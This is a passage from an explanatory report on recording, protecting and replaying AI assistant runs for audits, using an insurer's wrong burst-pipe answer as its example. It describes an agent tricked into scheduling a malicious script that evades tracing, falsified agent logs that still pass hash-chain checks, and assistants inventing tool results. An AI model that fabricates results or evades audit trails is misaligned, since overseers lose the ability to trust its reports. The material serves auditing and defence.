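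The version of ExecWeave that works on several operating systems often misses short programs because it takes periodic snapshots. In tests with 30 runs each, snapshots 20 milliseconds apart caught a program lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 runs, while snapshots half a second apart never caught it. The half-second snapshots caught a program lasting about a quarter of a second in only 13 runs. A plan lookup could easily finish that quickly, so a process missing from the record is weak evidence that the lookup never ran.

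ExecWeave also slowed the test programs. The median increase in running time was 408.8% for the shortest workload, 85.2% for the medium one and 62.3% for the longest. The shortest took about 0.09 seconds without ExecWeave and 0.47 seconds with it. These workloads mainly wrote files and started other programs. A chat assistant spends much of its time waiting for models, so the percentage increase could be smaller, but Wong and Chen did not measure this. An insurer might reasonably use ExecWeave to investigate a suspected fault and leave it off the rest of the time.

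AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier system with a much lower reported overhead. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. AgentSight reads messages to the model before encryption and replies after decryption. It also records the actions of the agent's process and any processes it starts. It then links a reply to an action using three clues: whether the action came from one of these processes, whether it followed the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether it contains a filename, address or command from the reply.

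AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%. This figure can't be fairly compared with ExecWeave's, because the tasks were different and AgentSight's included time spent waiting for a model. Zheng and colleagues' claim that the three clues together definitively establish causation seems too strong. An action that follows a reply and contains the same filename probably resulted from it, but coincidences are possible, and the team reports no error rate for its links. ExecWeave's more cautious label is better suited to an audit.

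*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that AgentSight also has trouble tracing delayed actions. In the paper's example, an attacker persuades an agent to schedule a malicious script, which the system's scheduler runs an hour later. AgentSight doesn't connect the script to the agent because the scheduler is outside the agent's family of processes and the delay is far too long.

AgentLoupe instead labels each file and network connection that an agent touches to show which model interaction was behind it. A program that later opens a labelled file inherits the label. If the insurer's lookup read a customer's plan from a file that an agent had written the night before, this method could connect the lookup to the interaction that produced the file. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8% and traced both attacks that the team staged. Bao and colleagues have not measured how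 often labels spread to unrelated programs or fail to reach the right ones.

### When another company runs the tool

All these methods work only on machines where the auditor can install them. Suppose a supplier manages the insurer's policy database, and the assistant reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications with tools and data. Wong and Chen note that the insurer's machine can provide evidence of the call and the network connection, but not of what the tool did on the supplier's side.

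Each company has part of the record:

| Question | Insurer's record | Supplier's record |
|---|---|---|
| Which customer number? | The number sent | The number received |
| Which data? | None | The database entry and when somebody last updated it |
| What result? | "Standard", as received | "Standard", as sent |
| How many attempts? | Every attempt made | Only the attempts that arrived |

An auditor with only the insurer's record can tell that the assistant received "Standard", but not whether the supplier read the customer's current entry or an old copy. With only the supplier's record, the auditor can tell what the supplier sent, but not whether the result reached the model.

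The two records are easiest to join if both companies pass on the trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* links to separate conventions for MCP. Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to match calls by time and customer number, allowing for differences between the two companies' clocks. If the insurer recorded a result but the supplier has no record of a matching call, the result may have come from a cache, the supplier may have lost the entry, or the assistant may have made the result up.

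The search can be split between companies too. Microsoft says clients can also reach a knowledge base in its search service over MCP, and that enforcing permissions is optional. An insurer that uses such a knowledge base should record the permissions it sent and request the activity log with each search.

A call can fail before or after the tool starts running. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) presents a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and an MCP tool and signs a record of every call. The proxy marks a request that failed before the tool ran as `executed=false`, and a tool that ran and then failed as `executed=true, ok=false`. The difference matters little for a plan lookup, which only reads data, but for a claim payment it could determine whether the insurer needs to check if money left the account.

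What a record can prove depends on who signs it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt with hashes of the input and the result. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. This would expose invented results like those Gurram found. But it wouldn't protect a customer from a dishonest insurer, because the insurer controls the software and the key.

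In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead. The supplier would sign hashes of the customer number and the result, along with the status and the time. An auditor could then check the insurer's saved values against a receipt that the insurer couldn't have forged.

Figuera acknowledges three limits. A call that the assistant never makes produces no receipt, the two companies could agree to lie, and suppliers currently have no reason to issue receipts. An insurer could give suppliers a reason by requiring receipts in its contracts.

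Model providers already sign some of their output so that they can check it when a customer sends it back. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning and Google signs parts of Gemini 3's responses, including tool requests. Third parties can't use these signatures to verify where the material came from, so an outside auditor can't use them to prove which model requested the plan lookup.

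## Protecting the record and keeping it long enough

A customer may dispute the burst-pipe answer months after the assistant gave it. By then, many people at the insurance company could have changed the record, and some of them would have a motive. For example, if someone had removed the current policy from the saved ranking, an auditor would blame a missing document instead of a search that found the right passage and dropped it.

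### A chain of three records

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets users add records but not change or delete them. Some databases offer this as a write-once setting with a fixed retention period. This prevents accidental and casual changes or deletions, but an administrator may be able to switch the setting off or copy an altered version of the log into a new database.

With a hash chain, an auditor can check the records themselves. A hash function such as SHA-256 produces a completely different hash if even one character of the text changes. Each record's hash covers its own content and the hash of the record before it:

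hash of record n = SHA-256(content of record n + hash of record n − 1)

A chain for part of the burst-pipe run might look like this, with invented four-character codes in place of real 64-character ones:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search ranked the outdated policy 1st and the current one 7th | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Plan lookup returned "Standard" | 7c1e | b204 |
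| 3 | Draft: the policy pays up to $10,000 | b204 | 5fa9 |

Suppose an employee removes the current policy from record 1. When an auditor hashes the new text, the result is e83d, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with e83d, record 2 still lists 7c1e as the previous hash. Updating record 2 changes its hash to 19d6, so record 3 no longer matches. Once the employee updates record 3 too, the chain ends in 40cb and every check succeeds.

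So anyone who can rewrite the whole chain can hide a change, unless somebody else knows that the chain used to end in 5fa9. Removing records from the end is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without record 3.

Digital signatures make the records harder to rewrite. The software signs each record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The employee would need the secret key to rebuild the chain. Signatures help the company catch a dishonest employee but, as with signed tool receipts, they don't protect the customer from the company, because it holds the key.

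An outside timestamp can protect the customer. The company sends the latest hash to an independent service, which signs it together with the time. If the service stamped 5fa9 on the evening of the run, the company can't later present the chain ending in 40cb as the original. The service receives only the hash, so it never sees what the customer wrote. A company that sends one hash a day can still alter a record for up to a day before the service timestamps it.

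### False records in a valid chain

These methods protect a record only after the software has written it, so they don't show that the record was originally accurate or complete.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and then made aider keep false records. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

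Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, it rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. A hash chain would not have prevented this, because it protects only what has been recorded.

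Checking a record against a second, separately kept one detects alterations better than reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human annotators, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers also kept a separate ledger of what passed between the agent and the model. Comparing it with the agent's own record revealed 64 of 66 alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

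Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why signing cannot replace the second record. Suppose the insurer says that every answer in March that quoted a limit used the current policy, and its signed log contains 300 such answers, all correct. Those may have been the only ones, or the assistant may also have given a wrong answer that the software failed to log. The signed log would be identical either way, so nobody could tell from it alone which happened.

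The insurer's statement is much easier to disprove than to support, because one authentic record of a wrong answer is enough to disprove it. To support it, an auditor needs a record from a system that the assistant's operators don't control and that every answer has to pass through, such as a message gateway run by another team. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's log has a valid signature but lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. The auditor can't yet conclude that the agent sent the fourth, since a person may have used the same account.

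Such protection seems to be rare. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces in the 71 works they surveyed. They chose those works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some systems. But Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by having language models inspect the code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, and the other 13 had nothing comparable.

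### AuditWeave

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library that records the steps of a run in a hash chain. Its six event types are source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. An attestation records that a person has reviewed and signed off on an earlier event. Each event also links to the events it depends on, so a reviewer can start from the $10,000 answer and follow the links back to the model call, the search and the outdated policy.

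Like other provenance graphs, this view leaves out anything that didn't feed into the answer. To find the current policy that was dropped, the auditor would have to open the retrieval event, and the policy would appear there only if the company had saved the full ranking.

In Nakrani's tests, adding an event took about 22 microseconds, 93 times as long as adding an unprotected entry to a list (0.24 microseconds) but still negligible compared with a model call. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events, with 500 trials of each, and the check caught every change.

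These trials didn't include an attack where someone recomputes the whole chain. At the speeds Nakrani measured, rebuilding 100,000 events would take about four seconds. AuditWeave doesn't yet send hashes to an outside service, so it can't detect this attack by itself.

The chain also needs little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 512 bytes per event for a chained log that keeps the full content elsewhere. At that size, an insurer with 10,000 questions a day and seven events per question would add about 36 megabytes to the log each day.

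### Recording who approved a change

A perfect record of the burst-pipe run would show that the system kept five passages, but not who chose that number or why. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose keeping such decisions in the same chain as the technical events. Their design covers a model's whole life, from training data to incidents after release, and has three types of entry for human decisions:

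- **An approval** authorises something, such as a new model version or a wider release.
- **A risk waiver** permits an exception to the usual controls, for a limited time or purpose.
- **An attestation** is a statement that something is true, for instance that an evaluation is complete.

Each entry names the person responsible, states their reasons, what the decision covers and any conditions, and cites supporting documents. The insurer's log might contain a waiver allowing the outdated policy to stay in the index until 30 June because some claims still fell under it. An auditor who found it would ask why the search didn't filter policies by date, instead of assuming that somebody forgot to delete a file.

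The team built a working version in Python. Its tools record training and serving events automatically, and staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line program. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, except the first, which uses the word "GENESIS" instead. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional additions to the design.

Ojewale and colleagues say that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it. Replaying the chain can reveal truncation only if the auditor knows the final hash or the number of records from another source. The reasons given in an approval also deserve some scepticism, because a person chose what to type.

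### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. This category covers certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III and certain AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

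| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26(6) | The deployer keeps logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 86 | The deployer explains certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 |

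Article 19 requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so six months is only the minimum. According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Providers that are financial institutions under EU rules on internal governance must keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. An insurer in this position would therefore need to check that law before deleting any logs after six months.

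These duties may not apply to older systems. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The EU's AI Office can also order companies to keep data and documents when it investigates systems under its supervision.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision that significantly affects them based on a high-risk system's output. The explanation covers "the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies to Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. It starts on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*), and the July regulation doesn't postpone it. However, the rules that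 classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

### Router scores and dropped passages

The burst-pipe assistant probably falls outside all of these duties, because the only insurance uses Annex III lists are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. But an insurer could use a similar system, with a router and a search step, to help set health insurance prices. It would then need to know whether the Act requires it to keep records like the router's score of 0.41 and the passage that ranked seventh.

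The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring after release, and the deployer's own monitoring. It sets a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That minimum includes the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* guide presents a similar list as the minimum for every high-risk system, which the official text doesn't support.

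The argument for keeping dropped passages is reasonable. If a pricing system regularly discards the current rules, people could pay the wrong price, and nobody could tell from a log of only the passages it kept. The argument for keeping router scores is weaker, since the name of the chosen model might be enough to notice that one model makes more mistakes. However, the Act requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a company could argue that inputs and outputs are enough. An insurer could probably comply without the scores, but it would have more trouble defending the loss of dropped passages once it knew that its search regularly discarded current rules.

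The duty to keep logs covers only logs that the system generates, so it doesn't apply to a score that the software never records. Once the score is part of the log that Article 12 requires, it must be kept for at least six months.

Technical standards may provide more detail. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 will set out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for AI system logging, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. Zhao reports that it had been at stage 50.20, part of the final-draft phase, since 28 August 2026. A European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) links both standards to Article 12.

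### Personal data in prompts

A customer with a flooded kitchen may give their name and address and mention that their mother, who uses a wheelchair, can't stay in the house. All of this can end up in the router's input, the search query and both models' prompts. The AI Act doesn't override the EU's data protection law (Article 2(7), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That law requires companies to limit the personal data they hold and to delete it when they no longer need it.

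Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimising personal content and preferring metadata to raw text. This protects customers, but it leaves the passages and the draft out of the record, as OpenTelemetry's default settings do. A sensible compromise is to keep the text for a limited time under strict access rules and log every access.

Deleting text can also break a hash chain. If the customer's message is part of record 1, removing it changes that record's hash, and an auditor can't tell lawful deletion from tampering. The company can avoid this by storing the message separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the message without changing the chain, and add a new record with the date and reason for the deletion.

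A hash can be used to confirm a text but not to recover it, yet it gives little privacy when the text is short. If the insurer sells three plans, anyone with the hash of a plan name can hash all three names and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, storing that value with the text, and deleting both together.

Many companies also sign zero-retention contracts, under which a model provider doesn't keep prompts or answers. This leaves fewer places where personal data could leak, but it also removes a copy that the insurer can't alter. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy of every model call matched their own ledger exactly. An insurer with such a contract would need another source for a second record, such as a gateway that a different company runs.

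### Full text, encrypted text or hashes

| What the company keeps | What an auditor can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read everything the models received and wrote | The company deletes it early, or never saves it, because of the personal data |
| Encrypted text with controlled access | Read the runs that the key holder unlocks | The key is lost, or the key holder unlocks only favourable runs |
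| Hashes with references | Check whether a text from elsewhere is the original | Nobody has the original text any more |

The full text is the most useful for the burst-pipe complaint because an auditor can search it for $10,000 and find every other customer who received that figure. It is also the most damaging if it leaks.

Encryption reduces that risk. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the content of each event and lets the operator reveal single events to an auditor. The auditor can read the burst-pipe run without seeing other customers' conversations. But a company that chooses what to reveal could reveal the draft and withhold the search ranking, so the auditor should select the events from the complete chain. Encryption also adds a risk, because an owner who loses the private key in Figuera's proposed receipt system can never read past receipts again.

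Hashes with references take the least storage, but they depend on somebody preserving the text. If the reference leads to the live policy index and an editor has since changed the passage, the hashes won't match. The auditor can then tell that the text has changed, but not whether the figure in the old version was $10,000 or $5,000.

For an insurer, the best arrangement is probably to encrypt the full text, put its hash in the chain, and send the latest hash to an outside service every day. A second person or organisation should hold a copy of the encryption key. If a supplier stores the logs, its contract should specify who receives them when the contract ends. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that AI systems often outlast the contracts for the services that keep their logs.

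Six months may be too short. Suppose another customer had asked about burst pipes in January, been told $10,000, and decided against buying extra cover. If their pipe burst in August, the insurer could already have deleted the log, and the auditor would have to report that nobody can establish what the assistant told them. The insurer should keep the text for at least as long as customers can bring a claim. A saved prompt does become less useful for testing once the provider has retired the model.

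## Replaying a run and measuring how faithful the replay is

If the insurance company has kept the full text of the burst-pipe run and can still call both models, it can replay the run from the start or from a saved point. An auditor will want to change something, such as the order of the passages, and see whether the answer changes. But the answer may change even without an edit, so the auditor first has to measure how often an unedited replay gives the same result.

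### Why the same input can give another answer

The most familiar cause of differences between runs is sampling, the randomness in how a model generates words. If the small model gives "$10,000" a probability of 0.8 at some point in the draft, about one run in five will produce something else at that point.

Repeated runs often differ even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a Qwen3 model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

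The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces, and the way it splits them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' questions can alter the last digits of the small model's calculations. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one ranks first.

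*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can change the answers too. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

Total scores can hide these changes. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on shortening the history that long-running agents carry, ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature 0. In six of them, the number of solved tasks changed by only one to three, but the second run failed two to seven tasks that the first had solved and solved two to five that the first had not.

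Other causes lie outside the models. A new search may return different passages if the index has changed, and the plan lookup will return a different plan if the customer has since upgraded.

### What serving software can now repeat

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the rounding problem by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the graphics processor. Its batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the new kernels and 26 without them.

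Two widely used open-source programs for running models now offer similar modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature for recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips that an operator has to switch on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that can also repeat random choices at temperatures above 0 if each request uses the same seed.

These modes work fully with some models and only partly with others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores from which a model's token probabilities are calculated. The tests varied the batch size, how the software divided the prompt, whether the model was writing text or reading it back, and whether the software reused earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four vLLM and SGLang set-ups tested produced matching scores in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category. Gemma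 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so an auditor should check that list before relying on the mode. A mismatch in the scores changes the text only if it changes which token the software picks.

Deterministic inference has been slow, which *LLM-42* (2026) suggests may be why operators mostly keep it for debugging and verification. In November 2026, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues) reported a method that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

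The operator needs to have switched the mode on before the original run. If the insurer switches it on only after the complaint, the replays may all match one another but still differ from the original draft, because the small model wrote that draft under a server load that nobody can recreate.

Customers of a hosted model usually have less control. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seeds at temperature 1. None of the four completions they could compare matched the original. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

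### When the logged model is no longer there

The model name in a log may refer to a different model by the time an auditor replays the run. On 10 September 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash and said it was phasing out V4 Pro. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would route every request for `deepseek-v4-pro` to V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro launched. Anyone replaying an earlier V4 Pro run after the switch would have received answers from a smaller model with a new architecture.

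DeepSeek withdrew the plan a day later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 11 September, in *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), that the company would keep serving V4 Pro in response to user demand.

The same thing did happen to a cheaper model, V4 Flash. DeepSeek retired it and temporarily routes requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1 Flash (*Change Log*, 2026). If the insurer's small model had been V4 Flash, a replay using the logged name would run without an error but test the wrong model.

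DeepSeek kept V4 Pro available, but on 13 August it replaced the preview version with the finished one under the same name. Logs from June and September can therefore both list `deepseek-v4-pro` even though different versions wrote the answers. On 17 October, DeepSeek likewise moved the name `deepseek-flash` to a new version.

Open weights offer a way around this. DeepSeek (2026) released the V4 preview as open source in April, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists the September and October weights as separate downloads. A company that knows which version it used can run that version itself, though probably on different hardware. Closed models don't allow this. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. The insurer should therefore run its replays soon after a complaint arrives, while the provider still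 offers the model.

### Exact replay and replay in distribution

An exact replay repeats the original run token for token and call for call. A replay that matches only in distribution can differ each time, but over many repetitions it produces each outcome about as often as the original conditions would have. The auditor's question determines which kind is needed.

| Audit question | Replay needed |
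|---|---|
| Did the company's code pass the top five passages to the small model? | Exact, using recorded outputs |
| Does the small model produce the saved draft from this input and seed? | Exact, running the model again |
| Would this particular run have ended differently if one step had changed and every chance event had stayed the same? | Exact |
| How likely was the assistant to quote $10,000? | In distribution |
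| Would a different ranking have made $10,000 less likely? | In distribution, with and without the change |

Most questions about the burst-pipe answer concern likelihood, which is fortunate because the insurer can't control the servers that run its editing model. But answering these questions requires many replays, since one replay can't show how often anything happens.

### Recorded outputs, saved states and rebuilt runs

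The simplest replay reuses the recorded outputs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that saves the input and output each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision. In a full replay, the software returns every saved output, so the agent makes no model calls and repeats the recorded run. Only the ordinary code between those points runs again.

If the insurer replayed the burst-pipe run this way 50 times, it would get $10,000 every time. These replays wouldn't measure how reliably the small model gives that figure, because the small model would never run.

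Chronicle can also run selected steps live and take the rest from the record. Chawla and Koul tested this on six invented incidents. In one, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. Running the trading tool live against the recorded request showed that the original code made the mistake and the corrected code blocked it. A test that replaced every step with its recorded output failed both versions, because it never ran the tool. The incidents used simulated models, so they don't show how well the method works when a real model's output varies.

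Chronicle stops with an error if the agent reaches a replaced step more or fewer times than in the original run. It doesn't detect a change in the order of the steps if the counts stay the same. It also can't control a step that the developers forgot to mark, such as a function that reads the clock.

Replays stay closer to the original run when they use recorded tool results. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared the sequence of calls in new runs with the recorded sequence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Replays with recorded tool results scored 0.92 to 0.94, and completely live reruns scored 0.68 to 0.70. Some of the difference arose because the replays also forced the model's choice of tools. An auditor can't force that choice when testing whether the model would have chosen another tool.

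A second method saves the state of the whole system partway through a run, including its files, memory and data, and restores it later. This saves time when the step of interest comes late in a long run. A third method rebuilds the state by repeating the recorded actions from the start up to that step. Rebuilding takes longer, but it can recreate details that nobody thought to save.

### Identical snapshots that did not replay the run

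Restoring a saved state can fail without any sign of trouble. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with AgentCE-Bench, a set of tasks with simulated tools. They made the tools fail at random, in 5% of calls in one condition and 20% in another. A fixed program, not a language model, chose every action. They took snapshots of 24 states partway through runs, restored copies, and compared what the copies did next with what the original (live) run did. They confirmed with hashes that the copies of each snapshot were identical.

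Each copy started with the same random seed as its live run. The five copies of each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

The difference came from the random numbers. The software decides whether a tool call fails by taking the next number from a random stream. The seed fixes the whole stream, but the snapshot did not include how many numbers the run had already used. Suppose a call fails when its number is below 0.05 and the stream begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.91, 0.44. If the live run had used two numbers before the snapshot, its next two calls would get 0.91 and 0.44 and succeed. Every restored copy would start again at 0.62, so its second call would get 0.03 and fail.

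| Compared with the live run | States that differed at 5% failures | States that differed at 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh run with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| A state rebuilt by repeating the earlier steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| A restored snapshot, with a separate seed for each state | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| A restored snapshot, with one seed for all the states | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
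| A restored snapshot, with no seed | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| A restored snapshot that included the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Saving the position in the random number stream removed every difference. The rebuilt runs never had the problem, because repeating the earlier steps used up the same random numbers.

Comparing only final outcomes would have hidden the fault. The benchmark's grader gave the live runs and the copies the same result in all 24 states under every condition, because the program retried failed calls until they worked. A language model might instead give up or try another tool after an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change a model's behaviour.

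The experiment covers only 24 chosen states in one environment, so the counts don't estimate how often snapshots fail elsewhere. The researchers disclose that they added the test of agreement between seeded copies, and the version with a separate seed for each state, after seeing the results with a single seed. Adding them late doesn't weaken the main finding much, because the fault is easy to explain and the repair worked.

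AppWorld, a second test environment, had a different fault. It kept its databases in memory and, without reporting an error, did not load the restored files until the researchers cleared that memory. They noticed only because they had compared the restored data with the original.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who draws conclusions from restored states should publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. The reference has to be the live run or one rebuilt from the start, because restored runs may all be missing the same thing and still agree with each other.

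The insurer's own snapshot would also lack Anthropic's record of the sticky routing that sent the burst-pipe edit to Claude Opus 4.8. That record will have expired before a replay a week later, so a request for Claude Fable 5 might go to Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The company can avoid this by requesting Opus 4.8 by name.

### Deciding what has to match

Two runs can reach the same decision but use different tools or call them in a different order. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran models several times on each of a set of invented financial cases. In three runs on each of 50 cases about faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision every time on 84% of the cases, used the same set of tools on 56%, and called them in the same order on 26%.

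In one case, about a negative trade price, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only the first also called a tool to alert a person. Comparing only the decisions would miss this difference, which might matter a good deal to a compliance officer. Conversely, in three cases another model used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

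Khatchadourian's records also have two problems that could distort a measure of agreement. The logs listed a temperature of 0 for the Anthropic models, but the software never sent that setting. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, so some of the matching decisions may not have come from the model.

Some measures also depend on the number of replays. Suppose a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. The expected share of replays that match the original stays the same however many the auditor runs.

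### The burst-pipe baseline

For the burst-pipe run, the auditor takes the router's decision, the five passages and the word "Standard" from the record. The small model and Opus 4.8 run live with their original settings, and everything else stays unedited. A replay counts as a match if the final answer gives the wrong limit of $10,000.

The auditor runs 50 unedited replays, and 40 match the original on the stated property. In the other ten, the assistant tells the customer to check their policy documents and quotes no figure. The replay agreement rate is the share of unedited replays that match, here 40/50, or 0.80.

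Another 50 replays might give a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate, and it works better than simpler formulas when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.80, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or about 0.67 to 0.89. With 200 replays and the same rate, it would narrow to about 0.74 to 0.85.

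The auditor can conclude that, given the same passages and plan, the assistant will probably quote $10,000 to most customers who ask the same question. The company should therefore look for other customers who received this wrong answer.

The auditor also needs the baseline before editing any step. If one edited replay doesn't mention $10,000, the edit may have had no effect, because about one unedited replay in five doesn't mention it either. Three such replays in a row would be stronger evidence of an effect, since they would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the true rate is 0.80. If 35 of 50 edited replays gave the wrong answer, the result would still be inconclusive, because the drop of 0.10 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.27. If only ten were wrong, the edit would clearly have made a difference.

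All of this assumes the replays behave like the live service. The original answer alone can't confirm that, but other logged runs might. Suppose 30 other customers asked about burst pipes that month and the small model received the same passages. If 25 of them were told $10,000, the live rate of 0.83 fits the baseline. If only nine were told $10,000, something in the replay probably differs from the live service, and the auditor should find it before editing anything.

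The 0.80 applies only to the stated property. The rate for identical wording could be close to zero, and a replay that used search results from today's index would need a new baseline.

### Replaying tools that change things

The plan lookup only reads data, so running it 50 times would do little harm. If the assistant could also open claims or email customers, 50 careless replays could open 50 claims. The auditor should list every tool the assistant can call, including those it didn't use in the original run, since a replay may take a different path.

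Recorded results are the safest choice for any tool that changes something. If the tool itself has to run, Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where its actions have no outside effect. The sandbox should have its own passwords and keys, so that it can't reach real accounts even if it is set up wrong. Khatchadourian adds that the auditor should reset the sandbox between replays. Otherwise, the second replay might find the claim that the first one opened and behave differently.

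If the small model requests the customer's claims history during a replay but the original run never did, the recorded results won't include it. Khatchadourian says an experiment needs an explicit rule for such calls. Inventing a plausible result would be the worst rule. The auditor can stop the replay or answer from a copy of the data as it stood on the day of the original run.

The agreement rate should include stopped replays. If six of the ten replays that didn't match had stopped for this reason, leaving them out would raise the rate from 40/50 (0.80) to 40/44 (0.91) and make the assistant look more consistent than it is. The auditor should report how many replays stopped and why.

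The company should also label replay traces to distinguish them from customer conversations. Without a label, a later search for customers who were told $10,000 would include 40 replays as if they were real customers.

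## Testing whether the answer used the passages it cites

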